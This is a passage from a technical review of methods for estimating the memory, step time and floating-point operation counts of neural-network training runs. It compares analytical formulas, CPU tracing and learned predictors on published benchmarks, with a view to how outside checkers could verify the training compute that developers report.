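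The largest complication is the allocator, the part of the framework that manages the chip's memory. NVIDIA's *Memory Issues*, a page of its developer documentation, explains that PyTorch first looks for a suitable block in the memory it already holds, splits the block if it is too large, and requests new memory from the chip only if it finds none. PyTorch also rounds sizes up, and may reserve 2 MB for a 1 MB array. It can therefore hold much more memory than the arrays in use take up.

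Peak memory also depends on when blocks are freed. In an example from Shi and colleagues, freeing one block at a different moment lowers the peak from 196 MB to 118 MB, although the program handles the same arrays. If the old block is free when the next request arrives, PyTorch can reuse it; otherwise it has to reserve more memory. DNNMem simulates a basic allocator but leaves out the step in which PyTorch returns unused blocks to the chip before reporting that memory has run out. Gao, Gu and colleagues say these hidden factors are hard to model by hand partly because frameworks change quickly.

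### Tracing the first steps on an ordinary processor

An alternative is to run the real training program for a few steps on a CPU and record each time it reserves or frees memory. VeritasEst, from Shi and Elkhatib's paper, does this, as does its successor, xMem. PyTorch programs can run the same sequence of high-level steps on a CPU as on an AI chip, so the record includes memory used by the optimiser and surrounding code without requiring the AI chip.

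Both tools correct the CPU trace to reflect memory use on an AI chip. Gradients disappear from the CPU record soon after the program creates them, but they stay on the chip until the program clears them, so the tools extend their lifetime in the trace. The tools also discard temporary copies that only the CPU version makes, and mark Adam's running averages as permanent. VeritasEst does not capture the parameters being loaded onto the chip, so it assumes they take as much memory as the gradients, which was off by at most 1.2% in the team's checks. Both tools then replay the corrected sequence through a simulation of PyTorch's allocator to find the peak memory use.

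In several thousand runs on convolutional networks, VeritasEst had a median error of 5.5%. About 14% of its estimates failed, either because it wrongly predicted whether the job would fit on the chip or because the job crashed when limited to the predicted memory. A small underestimate can cause either kind of failure.

Shi and colleagues extended the tests to transformers, where xMem's typical error was about 4%. They also tested three larger language models on the 40 GB version of Nvidia's A100 data-centre chip.

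| Model | Parameters | xMem's median error | Median error of the rebuilt DNNMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 1.0% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 9.0% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 4.3% | 44.6% |

The team used two less demanding optimisers instead of Adam in these runs to make sure everything would fit. DNNMem's large errors here therefore cannot come from omitting Adam's running averages. Either the other gaps in static analysis matter more for language models, or the reconstruction handles them badly.

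The AI Office can request source code when it evaluates a model. With the training code, it could use CPU tracing to estimate memory itself instead of accepting the developer's estimate. But xMem works only for training on a single chip, and Shi and colleagues leave distributed training to future work. The largest model xMem was tested on has about a hundredth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B. Tracing a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B would need a machine with several terabytes of ordinary memory, and the trace would still not show how the developer had divided the work among thousands of chips.

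### A memory model for training on many chips

The memory model in *SlimPack* covers distributed training. Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Kuaishou, built it to compare ways of scheduling work across a cluster. It starts from a timeline of every forward and backward task on every chip. It counts parameters and optimiser state throughout, adds activations with each forward task, and removes them after the matching backward task. It also adjusts the total wherever the schedule includes recomputation or offloading.

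Liu and colleagues tested the model on a Llama-style network with 13 billion parameters, using 16 Nvidia chips with 80 GB of memory each. Over 11 training steps, its predictions of peak memory were always too low, by 1.6% on average. They think the likely cause is memory that the model leaves out, such as communication buffers.

This looks better than xMem's result, but the two teams measured memory differently. Liu and colleagues used a PyTorch counter that records the memory occupied by arrays and excludes blocks the allocator holds in reserve. Shi and colleagues measured all the memory in use on the chip, including that reserve, which is harder to predict and closer to what determines whether a run crashes. The SlimPack test also covers only one model and one cluster, whose settings the team knew exactly.

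Liu and colleagues describe their model as a conservative filter for schedules that would run out of memory. But a prediction that is always too low is not conservative for an engineer choosing a schedule, because it can approve one that then crashes. The same error is safe for a checker looking for impossible declarations. If even an underestimate exceeds the declared hardware's memory, the run could not have fitted as described, so the test is unlikely to flag an honest developer whose run did fit.

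## How learned cost predictors work

Learned cost predictors are statistical models that engineers fit to measured runs. They estimate how long a training step will take, how much memory the framework will reserve and how much electricity the chips will use. The computation graph shows how much arithmetic the step requires, but not these quantities. Engineers mostly use the predictors to schedule jobs on shared clusters, or to compare thousands of candidate designs without running them all.

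The predictions are in seconds, bytes and joules, so they can help check training compute only through the hardware-based estimate. In that estimate, a predictor could replace the Commission's assumed utilisation of 50% with a figure for the particular model. A predictor could also help estimate the number of steps, but only if the checker knows how long the run lasted and can divide that time by the predicted time per step. *Predicting the Computational Cost of Deep Learning Models* (Justus, Brennan and colleagues, 2018) splits training time into the time per epoch (a full pass through the training data) and the number of epochs, and predicts only the time per epoch.

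### Why equal operation counts can take different times

Dividing the operation count by the chip's peak speed gives a poor estimate of time, because the speed a chip achieves depends on the shape of the work, including how many matrices it multiplies at once. Lee, Phanishayee and Mahajan (2024), in *Forecasting GPU Performance for Deep Learning Training and Inference*, measured an H100 as it multiplied pairs of small matrices. The chip reached 53% of its peak speed with 32 pairs at once and 86% with 512, so each multiplication took 38% less time on average in the larger batch, though it required the same number of operations.

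Operations also differ in how much data they move. A large matrix multiplication uses each number many times, while adding two arrays uses each number once, so the chip spends most of an addition waiting for data from memory.

Training time and memory use can jump when the software switches algorithms. Bai, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *DNNAbacus*, measured the training of 29 well-known networks and found that, for some, time and peak memory changed abruptly at certain batch sizes between 100 and 200. They used logs to trace the changes to convolution, the main operation in image networks. A convolution can run by several algorithms, and the framework picks one during the run according to the array sizes and the free memory. One algorithm replaces multiplications with additions, and another needs a great deal of memory for some inputs. Two runs with almost the same graph can therefore differ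 in the arithmetic the chip performs as well as in time.

### Building and testing a predictor

The engineers first choose which cases to measure, because there are too many to measure them all. For fully connected layers, which are matrix multiplications, Justus and colleagues counted 30 billion possible combinations of batch size, dimensions and other settings, and measured 25,000 of them, chosen at random.

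They then run each case and record its cost. Single measurements are noisy, so Justus and colleagues took the median of five runs, and Lee and colleagues averaged 25. Energy needs longer measurements. *Multi-Level Modeling of Large Language Model Inference Latency and Energy* (2026), which covers finished models in use, describes repeating each operation for more than 10 seconds, reading the chip's energy counter before and after, and dividing the difference by the number of repetitions. The measuring method can also introduce errors. Bai and colleagues read memory use every 100 milliseconds, so they could have missed a shorter peak.

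Next, the engineers describe each case with numbers called features, which typically include the batch size, the array dimensions, the number of parameters and the chip's memory bandwidth. They then fit the statistical model by adjusting it until its predictions for these cases are close to the measurements.

Finally, the engineers test the predictor on cases they kept out of the fitting, and the result depends heavily on which cases they choose. A random choice will include close relatives of the fitted cases, perhaps the same network with a slightly different batch size. *Node-wise Feature Encoding for Neural Performance Prediction* (Grenier, Hammer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a predictor called FeatureFormer on 20,000 image networks from ten families. When the test cases came at random from every family, the average error in the predicted time of a forward pass was 2.6%. When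 the test set was a whole family left out of the fitting, the average error rose to 7.2%, and for VGG, an older family, it was 19%. The result on left-out families is the relevant one for a checker, because a developer's new model may not resemble anything outsiders have measured.

### From single layers to whole graphs

Justus and colleagues used a small neural network to predict the time for each layer separately. They added the layer times to get the time for one batch, then multiplied by the number of batches to get the time for an epoch. For comparison, they fitted a linear model and gave it each layer's operation count as an extra input. On Nvidia's V100 chip, the typical error for a forward and backward pass through a convolutional layer was 8.95 milliseconds with the linear model and 3.18 milliseconds with the neural network. They tested the sum of the layer times on only one complete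 network and plotted the results without giving an average error.

Adding up the predicted computational costs of individual layers can give the wrong total when the framework combines neighbouring operations, for example by fusing two of them into one kernel. DNNAbacus avoids this by predicting the cost of the whole network at once. Bai and colleagues used nine general features, including the operation count, and a table of how often each type of operation feeds into each other type. An automatic tool then chose among simple statistical methods such as random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

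On a random 30% of the runs, the average error was 0.9% for time and 2.8% for memory. The paper also gives average memory errors of 1.6% and 0.2% for the two frameworks it covers, which are inconsistent with the overall 2.8% because both are lower. On five networks absent from the fitting data, the error was about 8%.

A table of pairs loses the size and position of the individual operations. A graph network, a neural network that passes information between connected points of a graph, can keep both. *PerfSeer* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents one that reads the computation graph directly. The graph includes each operation's settings, FLOP count and memory traffic, as well as the size of the array that passes along each connection. The team ran more than 53,000 configurations of image networks on one type of chip, the Nvidia RTX 3090, and kept a quarter of them for the final test.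 The prediction error was 6.7% for training time and 2.5% for training memory.

Collecting data like this is slow but affordable. Each configuration took about a minute of chip time, so the whole set took nearly 900 hours. When Zhao and colleagues used only 1,000 configurations, the average error over all their targets rose from 5.1% to 15%. They did not test the predictor on a family of networks excluded from its training data, so the error on an unfamiliar design is probably higher than they report.

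PerfSeer also predicts utilisation, but in a different sense from the Commission's. It predicts how busy the chip's processing units are. They can be busy while the chip runs far below its peak speed, so a checker could not use this figure in a hardware-based estimate.

Both graph-based predictors take analytical counts as inputs. When Zhao and colleagues gave their model only the settings of each operation, the error for training time was 54%. Adding FLOP counts reduced it to 41%, and adding memory traffic reduced it to 26%. Grenier and colleagues started from a more complete description and gained less. Adding each operation's FLOP count lowered the error on left-out families from 7.70% to 7.55%, and also adding parameter counts and a rough measure of memory traffic lowered it to 7.20%. The gain was small, probably because the array shapes and other settings already contain most of the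 information in the counts.

This dependence matters when a checker compares an analytical estimate with a learned one. If the operation count leaves out a custom kernel, a predictor that uses the count has the same omission. Agreement between the two is then weaker evidence than agreement between methods with separate inputs.

### Predicting utilisation tile by tile

Lee and colleagues built NeuSight, a predictor that calculates a chip's physical limits and learns only how close the chip gets to them. A model trained to predict running time directly can give answers outside those limits when the chip is unfamiliar.

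Lee and colleagues' predictor relies on the way chips divide up work. A software library splits the output of a matrix multiplication into rectangular tiles, typically 32 to 256 numbers on a side, and assigns them to the chip's processing units. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 output split into 128 × 128 tiles gives 1,024 tiles. An H100 has 132 processing units, so it needs eight rounds, which Lee and colleagues call waves, and 32 of the units sit idle in the last one.

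The prediction for one operation follows from four formulas:

speed limit = the smaller of peak speed and (FLOP per byte moved × memory bandwidth)

utilisation = α − β / number of waves

time per tile = FLOP per tile / (speed limit × utilisation)

total time = time per tile × number of waves

A small neural network predicts α and β from properties of the operation and the chip. Utilisation here is a share of the operation's speed limit, which is lower than the chip's peak speed when memory is the bottleneck. With more waves, the chip has more independent work while it waits for data, so utilisation rises towards α. The design keeps utilisation below 1, so NeuSight never predicts a speed that the chip could not reach.

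Lee and colleagues fitted NeuSight to about 149,000 measured operations on five Nvidia chips released between 2016 and 2020. They then tested its predictions for whole language models on seven chips, three of which (the H100, the L4 and the 80 GB version of the A100) were absent from the fitting data. The average error was 8.9%, compared with 61% and 140% for two earlier predictors. The 8.9% is a slightly generous measure of accuracy on new hardware, because it includes four chips from the fitting data, and the 80 GB A100 differs from the 40 GB version in that data mainly in its memory.

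All of these measurements used 32-bit numbers, but developers mostly train large models with 16-bit or smaller numbers. *Training Time Prediction for Mixed Precision-based Distributed Training* (2026) predicts training time with lower-precision numbers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on eight H100s. Its average error was 9.8% for mixed precision and 10.6% for a 16-bit format absent from the fitting data.

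### Training on many chips

When many chips train one model, they spend part of the time exchanging data. In *Efficient Fine-Grained GPU Performance Modeling for Distributed Deep Learning of LLM*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) separately measured a language model's operations and the data exchanges between chips on each cluster. They fitted tree-based models to both sets of measurements and combined the predictions into a timeline.

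The timeline has to include waiting. In the runs they studied, each group of chips, called a stage, holds some of the layers and passes pieces of the batch on to the next. The time for one batch is

(pieces − 1 + stages) × (slowest forward pass + slowest backward pass) + gradient exchange + parameter update

With 16 pieces and four stages, the multiplier is 19 instead of 16, because the last stage has no work until the first piece reaches it, and the first stage is sometimes idle towards the end.

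Zhang and colleagues tested the method on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using up to 128 chips on two supercomputers. The average error was 5.0% on Perlmutter, which has A100 chips, and 9.4% on Vista, which has the newer GH200.

These errors are measured against the fastest batch in each run. This makes little difference on Perlmutter, where the average batch took less than 1% longer. On Vista, where every chip sits in a separate machine and all exchanges cross the network, the average batch took between 5% and 108% longer than the fastest. In the worst case, the fastest batch took 6.4 seconds and the average batch 13.3 seconds, while the prediction was about 5.9 seconds. Measured against average batches, the mean error on Vista is 32%, and all five predictions are too low. A checker who divided the length of that worst-case run by the predicted time would get more than twice the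 true number of steps.

The table compares the six predictors, but their errors cannot be used to rank them because each team chose its own runs and its own test. *LM-SimBench* (2026) provides a common set of measured distributed training runs for testing predictions of both the total and the individual operations.

| Predictor | Target | Measured data | Test | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
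| Justus and colleagues | Time per batch | Up to 50,000 convolutional and 25,000 fully connected layers | Convolutional layers, each of six chips left out in turn | 3.7 to 8.1 ms, depending on the chip |
| DNNAbacus, Bai and colleagues | Training time and peak memory | 17,300 runs of 29 networks on two chips, plus 5,500 random networks | Random 30% of the 17,300 runs; five unseen networks | 0.9% for time and 2.8% for memory; about 8% on unseen networks |
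| PerfSeer, Zhao and colleagues | Time, memory and processor activity | Over 53,000 configurations on one chip | A quarter of the data | 5.1% over all targets |
| FeatureFormer, Grenier and colleagues | Time and energy of a forward pass | 20,000 image networks, with one chip for time and another for energy | Each of ten families left out in turn | 7.2% for time, 6.6% for energy |
| NeuSight, Lee and colleagues | Time for training or use | About 149,000 operations on five Nvidia chips | Language models on seven chips, three of them new | 8.9% |
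| Zhang and colleagues | Time of the fastest training batch | Operations and data exchanges on two supercomputers | Real training of three language models | 5.0% and 9.4% |

### New operations, chips and software

Every predictor depends on past measurements, but developers of large models keep changing what they run, including by adding new operations. If NeuSight has no fitted model for an operation, it divides the data moved by the memory bandwidth, which treats memory as the bottleneck. This works well for looking up tokens in a table, but it can give a time that is much too short for a new kernel that does heavy arithmetic. On an H100, for example, the predicted time for an operation that moves one gigabyte is 0.3 milliseconds, however many multiplications it performs.

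Predictors tend instead to overestimate times for chips newer than those in the fitting data. When Justus and colleagues left the V100, the newest chip they had, out of the fitting data, their predictor overestimated its times because none of the remaining chips was as fast. Lee and colleagues found errors of up to 127% when they applied an older predictor, fitted to earlier chips, to matrix multiplications on the A100.

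A larger statistical model doesn't solve the problem. Lee and colleagues fitted neural networks to matrix multiplications with dimensions up to 1,024 and tested them on larger multiplications. An eight-layer network had an error of 28% inside the fitted range and 71% outside it. A 16-layer network had a lower error inside the range, at 22%, but a higher error outside it, at 81%.

The usual way to extend a learned predictor to a new chip is to take new measurements on it. *Multi-Level Modeling of Large Language Model Inference Latency and Energy* proposes running an automated set of 1,200 measurements and then briefly refitting its model. This is cheap for anyone who can rent the chip, but an outsider may be unable to measure a processor that a company designs and keeps in its own data centres. NeuSight needs only published specifications, but a company doesn't have to publish them for a chip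 it doesn't sell.

Software updates can make old measurements obsolete even on the same chip. A new version of a library may use a different algorithm for a convolution, or fuse operations that used to run separately, even though the model's graph hasn't changed. DNNAbacus's measurements used PyTorch 1.8.1, and NeuSight's Nvidia measurements used version 2.1.0. These papers do not seem to test a predictor before and after an update, so it is unclear how much accuracy it would lose. A checker would need to know which software versions the developer used and whether they changed during a months-long run.

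### The gap in scale

Zhao and colleagues report that their networks range from 49 million to 22 trillion FLOP. They do not define the figure, but their software counts operations from an exported graph of the network, so it is probably the number of operations in a forward pass on one batch. Adding the backward pass triples the count, to about 6.6 × 10^13 FLOP for their largest training step.

Now take a model with 405 billion parameters and a batch of 16 million tokens. One training step requires

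6 × 405 × 10^9 × 16 × 10^6 = 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP

This is about 600,000 times PerfSeer's largest step. PerfSeer's largest and smallest networks differ by a factor of only 450,000, so a prediction for the large model would have to extrapolate over a wider range than the data cover. It would also have to carry over from image networks on one chip to a transformer on thousands of chips.

The gap is much smaller per chip. Meta used 16,384 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, and dividing the step evenly among that many gives 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP per chip, or 36 times PerfSeer's largest.

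Predictors that work with single operations start even closer to the scale of large models. The largest multiplication in a Llama 3.1 405B layer, for one sequence of 8,192 tokens, uses a parameter matrix of 16,384 × 53,248. This is just within the range that Lee and colleagues measured for layers, which extends to 8,192 rows of data and dimensions of 65,536. Attention falls outside their range because their measurements of the type of multiplication it uses stop at dimensions of 1,024, an eighth of Llama's usual context length.

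The largest step that Zhang and colleagues predicted passed about a million tokens through a 20-billion-parameter model. That takes roughly 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP, about 300 times less than the step of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Their measurements cover model widths up to about 8,000, half of Llama's. A standard decision tree returns values close to those it was fitted to, so its predictions level off beyond the largest measured case, although Zhang and colleagues describe their tree-based models as able to extrapolate. Predicting Llama's step would first require measuring wider layers, which is feasible because a single layer needs only a few chips.

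The difference in chip count is harder to correct for. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 128 times as many chips as Zhang and colleagues used in their largest test, and network delays on Vista were already enough to double the average batch time. A run of several weeks also includes restarts after hardware failures, which a prediction for one step leaves out.

Formulas have so far been tested at larger scales than fitted models. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 analytical study whose estimates came within 10% of Nvidia's published results for up to 3,072 chips and models of up to about a trillion parameters. An outsider would need measurements from a cluster of similar size to fit a predictor for the largest runs, and the companies with such clusters are largely the ones whose figures need checking.

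## Analytical and learned estimates tested on the same workloads

A few recent studies compare formulas' and fitted models' estimates of memory and time on the same workloads. The nearest equivalent for FLOP, the quantity the laws use, is a test in which language models count the operations in GPU code.

### Memory

*GPU Memory and Utilization Estimation for Training-Aware Resource Management* compares three ways of estimating the peak memory of a training job. Horus adds up array sizes with a formula. FakeTensor, a part of PyTorch, runs the model's code on placeholder tensors that hold no data. GPUMemNet, which the researchers built, is a learned classifier. The researchers measured actual memory use on 40 GB A100 GPUs. They left out DNNMem because its code is not public.

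Horus overestimated memory across the simple, fully connected networks in the test. The team attributes this to memory savings the formula leaves out, such as PyTorch reusing memory from arrays it no longer needs. The paper plots these results but doesn't give an average error.

The team tested FakeTensor on 2,030 configurations from a library of image networks. Its estimates were consistently too low because they leave out the allocator's reserve, temporary buffers and the optimiser's data. The median error was 1.16 GB. Ninety per cent of the estimates were within 2.82 GB of the measured value, 95% within 3.84 GB and 99% within 6.82 GB, while about one in 200 were off by more than 8 GB.

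The team suggests adding a safety margin, such as 4 GB. Even then, almost one job in twenty would have too little memory and could crash if a scheduler relied on the estimate. As with SlimPack, low estimates suit a checker looking for impossible declarations, who would do better without the margin. The more serious problem for a checker is that FakeTensor gives no estimate for many transformers, because their code uses operations it does not support.

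GPUMemNet predicts a range for memory use instead of an exact figure, because memory use rises in steps as a network grows and the team found that a model fitted to exact values fits these jumps poorly. The classifier's inputs include the batch size, the numbers of parameters and activations, and the number of layers of each type. The team generated networks at random, trained each for one minute to measure its memory use, and held back 30% of the data for testing. The table gives results for two versions of the classifier.

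| Networks tested | Width of each memory range | Share placed in the correct range |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 GB | 95% and 97% |
| Fully connected | 2 GB | 97% and 98% |
| Convolutional | 8 GB | 83% and 81% |
| Transformers | 8 GB | 88% and 86% |

The paper's introduction reports accuracy of up to 97% for simple networks and 82–87% for the other two types. These figures are less impressive than they sound because the classifier had few ranges to choose from. The fully connected networks all needed between 1.4 and 4.9 GB, so with 2 GB ranges only three were plausible. With 8 GB ranges on a 40 GB chip, there were about five. Accuracy fell when the team tried narrower ranges for convolutional networks and transformers.

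An estimate counted as correct on this scale can also be off by almost 8 GB, the width of a range. FakeTensor came within 8 GB in 99.5% of its runs. The two methods were tested on different networks, so these percentages don't show whether FakeTensor or the learned method, GPUMemNet, is more accurate.

The fairer test applied all three methods to well-known models that the classifier had not seen. GPUMemNet's estimates were the closest overall and almost never too low. Horus's estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. FakeTensor's were usually too low, and it failed on the transformers. The paper again presents these results only as a plot, and GPUMemNet is the team's own method.

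GPUMemNet's largest error was on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The team traced the error to one-dimensional convolution layers, which were absent from the transformers used for fitting. In the widely used Hugging Face version of GPT-2, this type of layer is an ordinary matrix multiplication under another name. A person counting operations or bytes would treat the two alike, but GPUMemNet's classifier cannot, because its inputs are the numbers of each type of layer. GPUMemNet had no estimate for DLRM, a recommendation model of a type it had not been fitted to.

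The team also tried to predict utilisation from the same data, using three measures of how busy a chip's processing units and memory are. For each measure, the classifier only had to choose between low, medium and high. On transformers it was right 82%, 68% and 62% of the time, and the team calls its attempts unsuccessful. These measures, like PerfSeer's, differ from the utilisation that a hardware-based estimate needs, but the results suggest that utilisation may be hard to predict from a summary of the architecture.

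### Training time on a single chip

The PreRun benchmark, from *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a job's duration can be predicted before it starts. It contains 801 training records and 1,884 inference records (runs of finished models) collected on a university cluster. Each job description includes the model, the chip, the batch size and the number of epochs or steps, but no measurements from the run itself. The training runs all used one chip.

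The team fitted standard statistical models to 635 of the training runs and used them to predict the durations of the other 166. It also gave the descriptions to three language models, either with no examples or with five example runs and their durations. The team timed the 586 runs that used custom training code differently from the 215 that used Trainer, a ready-made program from Hugging Face. The table gives the average error for each group.

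| Predictor | Custom code (121 runs) | Trainer (45 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Median duration of the fitted runs | 149.8% | 50.5% |
| Linear regression | 30.9% | 27.6% |
| Random forest | 36.4% | 33.0% |
| LightGBM, another method based on decision trees | 45.7% | 27.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no examples | 27.4% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, five examples | 38.6% | 19.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no examples | 237.6% | 68.9% |
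| GPT-OSS-120B, five examples | 329.8% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no examples | 505.1% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, five examples | 372.1% | 38.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest average error in both groups, without examples for custom code and with examples for the other group. For custom code, the five examples led it to predict longer times on 97 of the 121 runs and increased its average error. The team could not establish why. A checker would have had no good basis for choosing the more accurate setting in advance.

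These errors are several times larger than the 5–10% that the better predictors of single training steps achieve. The task is harder in some ways, because the time covers a whole job, including loading data and writing logs, and the predictors receive a list of settings instead of a computation graph. The measurements are also rougher, because most of the custom scripts stopped the clock without first making sure the chip had finished.

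PreRun also measured a separate set of 64 text-generation settings much more carefully, timing each one 30 times over three launches. On the 16 held-out settings, the average error was 5.0% for the random forest and 4.6% for LightGBM. The set covered only two small models on one chip, generating text instead of training, so the lower error may reflect an easier task as well as better data.

The training results may also be too optimistic. Molakalapalli and colleagues inspected the 166 test runs while developing their methods, so the runs are not an untouched test set. Earlier data cleaning had removed outliers and jobs that spent more than 80% of their time loading data, which are probably among the hardest to predict.

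### A formula with and without a learned correction

The most direct comparison of analytical and learned methods in PreRun covers 42 forward passes, 40 of them through text models and two through image models. None was a training run. The analytical method is a roofline estimate, which calculates how long the arithmetic would take at the chip's peak speed and how long the data would take to move at its peak memory bandwidth. The longer of the two is the prediction:

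time = the larger of (FLOP ÷ peak speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

For example, by the benchmark's formulas, one forward pass of BERT, a 12-layer text model, on a batch of 32 texts with 512 tokens each needs 3.1 × 10^12 FLOP and moves 23 GB. For an A100 using 32-bit numbers, the team assumes a peak of 19.5 trillion FLOP/s and 1,555 GB per second. The arithmetic would take 159 milliseconds and the data movement 15, so the estimate is the longer of the two, 159 milliseconds.

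On its own, this method was wrong by 56% on average, and all 42 estimates were too low. Underestimates are expected because the formula assumes a perfectly efficient chip, adds no overhead and leaves out smaller operations such as normalisation. The estimate is close to a lower limit on the time, so a checker could use it to reject a claim that a run finished impossibly fast, but it is a poor guide to how long the run should have taken.

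Molakalapalli and colleagues then fitted a LightGBM model to 106 other forward passes to predict the factor by which the formula is wrong. This correction reduced the average error to 14.5%. They also fitted the same kind of model to predict the time directly from the same inputs, including the formula's estimate, and its average error was 18.1%. The difference is much larger in absolute terms, 2.75 milliseconds against 11.9, so the correction's advantage over direct prediction was greatest on the longer passes. This is probably because the formula already captures how time grows with the size of the job, so the model only has to predict a factor that varies much less.

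This kind of correction can also compensate for wrong inputs. The team's peak figures for the A100 are for a different version of the chip from the one in its records, which affects 15 of the 42 passes. The formula cannot correct for this error, but a model fitted to measurements from the real chip can correct for much of it.

### Planners for many chips

Engineers use programs called planners to decide how to divide a training job among many chips. A planner predicts the speed of each possible division and recommends the best. Planners' predictions are useful to someone checking reported compute because they cover large language models on several chips.

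*MemX* (Meng, Sun and Zhu, 2026) describes a planner for clusters that mix chips from different manufacturers. The planner measures a small selection of settings, interpolates between them, and fits decision trees to the result. In tests on Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using 20 chips from three manufacturers, its estimates of the time for one training step had an average error of 12.2% and a maximum error of 29.8%.

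The same paper tests four rival planners. The average error was 14.9% for Metis, 43.5% for HexiScale, 54.4% for FaSOP and 66.4% for AMP. HexiScale, which uses formulas and no measurements, had errors above 50% in half of its cases. AMP and FaSOP each had errors that large in 61.5% of theirs.

The comparison is uneven because Meng and colleagues evaluated MemX on 1,628 configurations but each rival on no more than 24. The 61.5% for AMP and FaSOP is eight cases out of 13, and Metis had only eight configurations, too few to show that MemX is better. FaSOP's code is not public, and the team rebuilt it on top of AMP's. The team also does not state which of the 1,628 configurations it used to fit MemX, so the 12.2% may partly reflect cases MemX was fitted to.

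The paper extends the results to 40 and 60 chips, with average errors of 14.2% and 16.2%, though the text gives the second figure as 14.9%. Because the team had no larger cluster, it constructed the "true" times by repeating and rescaling stages measured on 20 chips. The test therefore could not reveal any new delay that appears when more chips exchange data. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the test checks their method's internal consistency and cannot replace a real run.

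*RPEG* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) presents an analytical planner for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a language model generates answers and learns from scores for them. Its formulas add up the time for matrix multiplication, communication, idle stages and the optimiser. They use speeds measured by first running small tests on the cluster, rather than speeds from the manufacturer's specifications.

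Besta and colleagues compared the predictions with measurements for 123 configurations of Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, running on 1 to 128 Nvidia GH200 chips. The average error was 15.5% for time and 15.1% for peak memory. The times are for single operations of the pipeline, such as one round of generating answers or one training update, not whole runs. The memory estimates for generation and inference were consistently too low because the formulas omit the 2–3 GB that Nvidia's software occupies on every chip.

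RPEG's formulas and MemX's decision trees therefore have similar errors. PreRun's roofline estimate also has a similar error after correction, but without any measurements it was off by more than half. The workloads differ too much for a gap of two or three percentage points to matter, but the results suggest that measuring the hardware is more important than choosing between a formula and a fitted model. Measurement doesn't guarantee a good prediction, though. According to Meng and colleagues, AMP measures every configuration it considers, and it still had the largest error.

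Planners can also tolerate errors that a checker cannot, because a planner only needs to put the options in the right order. RPEG ranked 95.4% of all pairs of configurations correctly by time, despite an average error of 15.5%, because errors that affect every option alike leave the order unchanged. Meng and colleagues likewise argue that their search depends more on ranking than on absolute accuracy. A checker compares one declared run with a fixed legal threshold, so it needs an accurate absolute figure.

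### Counting FLOP in GPU code

*Counting Without Running* (Bolet, Georgakoudis and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can count a program's floating-point operations by reading it. Its benchmark, gpuFLOPBench, contains 577 kernels from a general collection of GPU programs. For each kernel, the language model receives the source code, the command-line inputs and the kernel's launch settings. The correct count comes from running the kernel on an Nvidia RTX 3080 with a profiler, a tool that records which operations the chip performs.

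The team divided the kernels into 204 easy ones, where the source code determines the count, and 373 hard ones, where the count also depends on the compiler or the data. It first used language models to sort them, but found so many mistakes that it switched to people.

On the easy kernels, the newest language models in the test, such as OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, always identified the type of floating-point work correctly. This is a less demanding task than giving the exact number of operations. On kernels with hidden operations, the counts from every model were wrong by orders of magnitude. Newer language models may do better, but the features that make these kernels hard are properties of the code and the compiler:

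- **Division.** The compiler replaces a division with an approximate answer and several multiplications and additions that refine it, so one operation in the source becomes many on the chip.
- **Special functions.** A cosine also expands into a series of operations, and their number can depend on the input.
- **Repeated expressions.** If the same calculation appears twice in the source, the compiler may perform it only once, which lowers the count.
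- **Branches that depend on data.** A section of code may run for some values and not for others, and the values are unknown until the program runs.
- **Library functions.** The source contains only the function's name, and for some Nvidia libraries the code behind it is secret.

Most of these problems would barely change the count for a large transformer, because scalar operations make up so little of it (less than 0.1% for Llama 3.1 405B). Overestimating them tenfold would add about 1% to the total. But a thousandfold overestimate would double it, so a checker who used a language model for this work would still need to do the rough count by hand.

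Bolet and colleagues also found that the count of floating-point operations stayed the same when they compiled the code for three generations of Nvidia chips, so a checker could count operations on one chip and apply the result to another. However, the correct answers in gpuFLOPBench count the operations the chip performs, including those the compiler adds, while the legal figure is closer to what the design requires. A language model could therefore score perfectly on the benchmark and still give a different number from the one a provider should report.

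A more promising use of language models is to supply formulas for custom kernels that PyTorch's counter does not recognise. gpuFLOPBench doesn't test this directly, because its kernels do not come from the training code of large models. It also doesn't compare language models with an ordinary operation counter on a complete network.

### The results side by side

The last column of the table records whether each test went beyond the cases used for fitting. Methods with nothing fitted may still be wrong for operations or hardware that their formulas do not cover.

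| Method | Quantity | Test set | Error | Beyond the fitted range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horus, formula | Peak memory | Fully connected networks and well-known models | Too high on the first, both directions on the second; plotted only | Nothing fitted |
| FakeTensor, array shapes | Peak memory | 2,030 image-network configurations | Median 1.16 GB; 95% within 3.84 GB | Nothing fitted; no estimate for many transformers |
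| GPUMemNet, learned classifier | Range of peak memory | Randomly generated networks | 2–5% in the wrong range for simple networks, 12–19% for others | Yes, on well-known models; worst on GPT-2 |
| Regression and decision trees, PreRun | Duration of training | 166 runs on one chip each | 27.5–45.7% | No, same cluster |
| Claude Opus 5.5, PreRun | Duration of training | The same 166 runs | 19.6–41.3% | Not fitted; at most five examples |
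| Roofline formula, PreRun | Time of a forward pass | 42 passes | 56.0% | Nothing fitted |
| Roofline formula with learned correction, PreRun | Time of a forward pass | The same 42 passes | 14.5% | No, same cluster |
| MemX, Meng and colleagues | Time of a training step | 1,628 configurations on 20 chips | 12.2%; at most 29.8% | Only in simulation |
| RPEG, Besta and colleagues | Time and peak memory of single operations | 123 configurations on up to 128 chips | 15.5% and 15.1% | Formulas calibrated on the same type of hardware |
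| Language models, Bolet and colleagues | FLOP of a kernel | 577 kernels | Orders of magnitude where operations are hidden | Not fitted |

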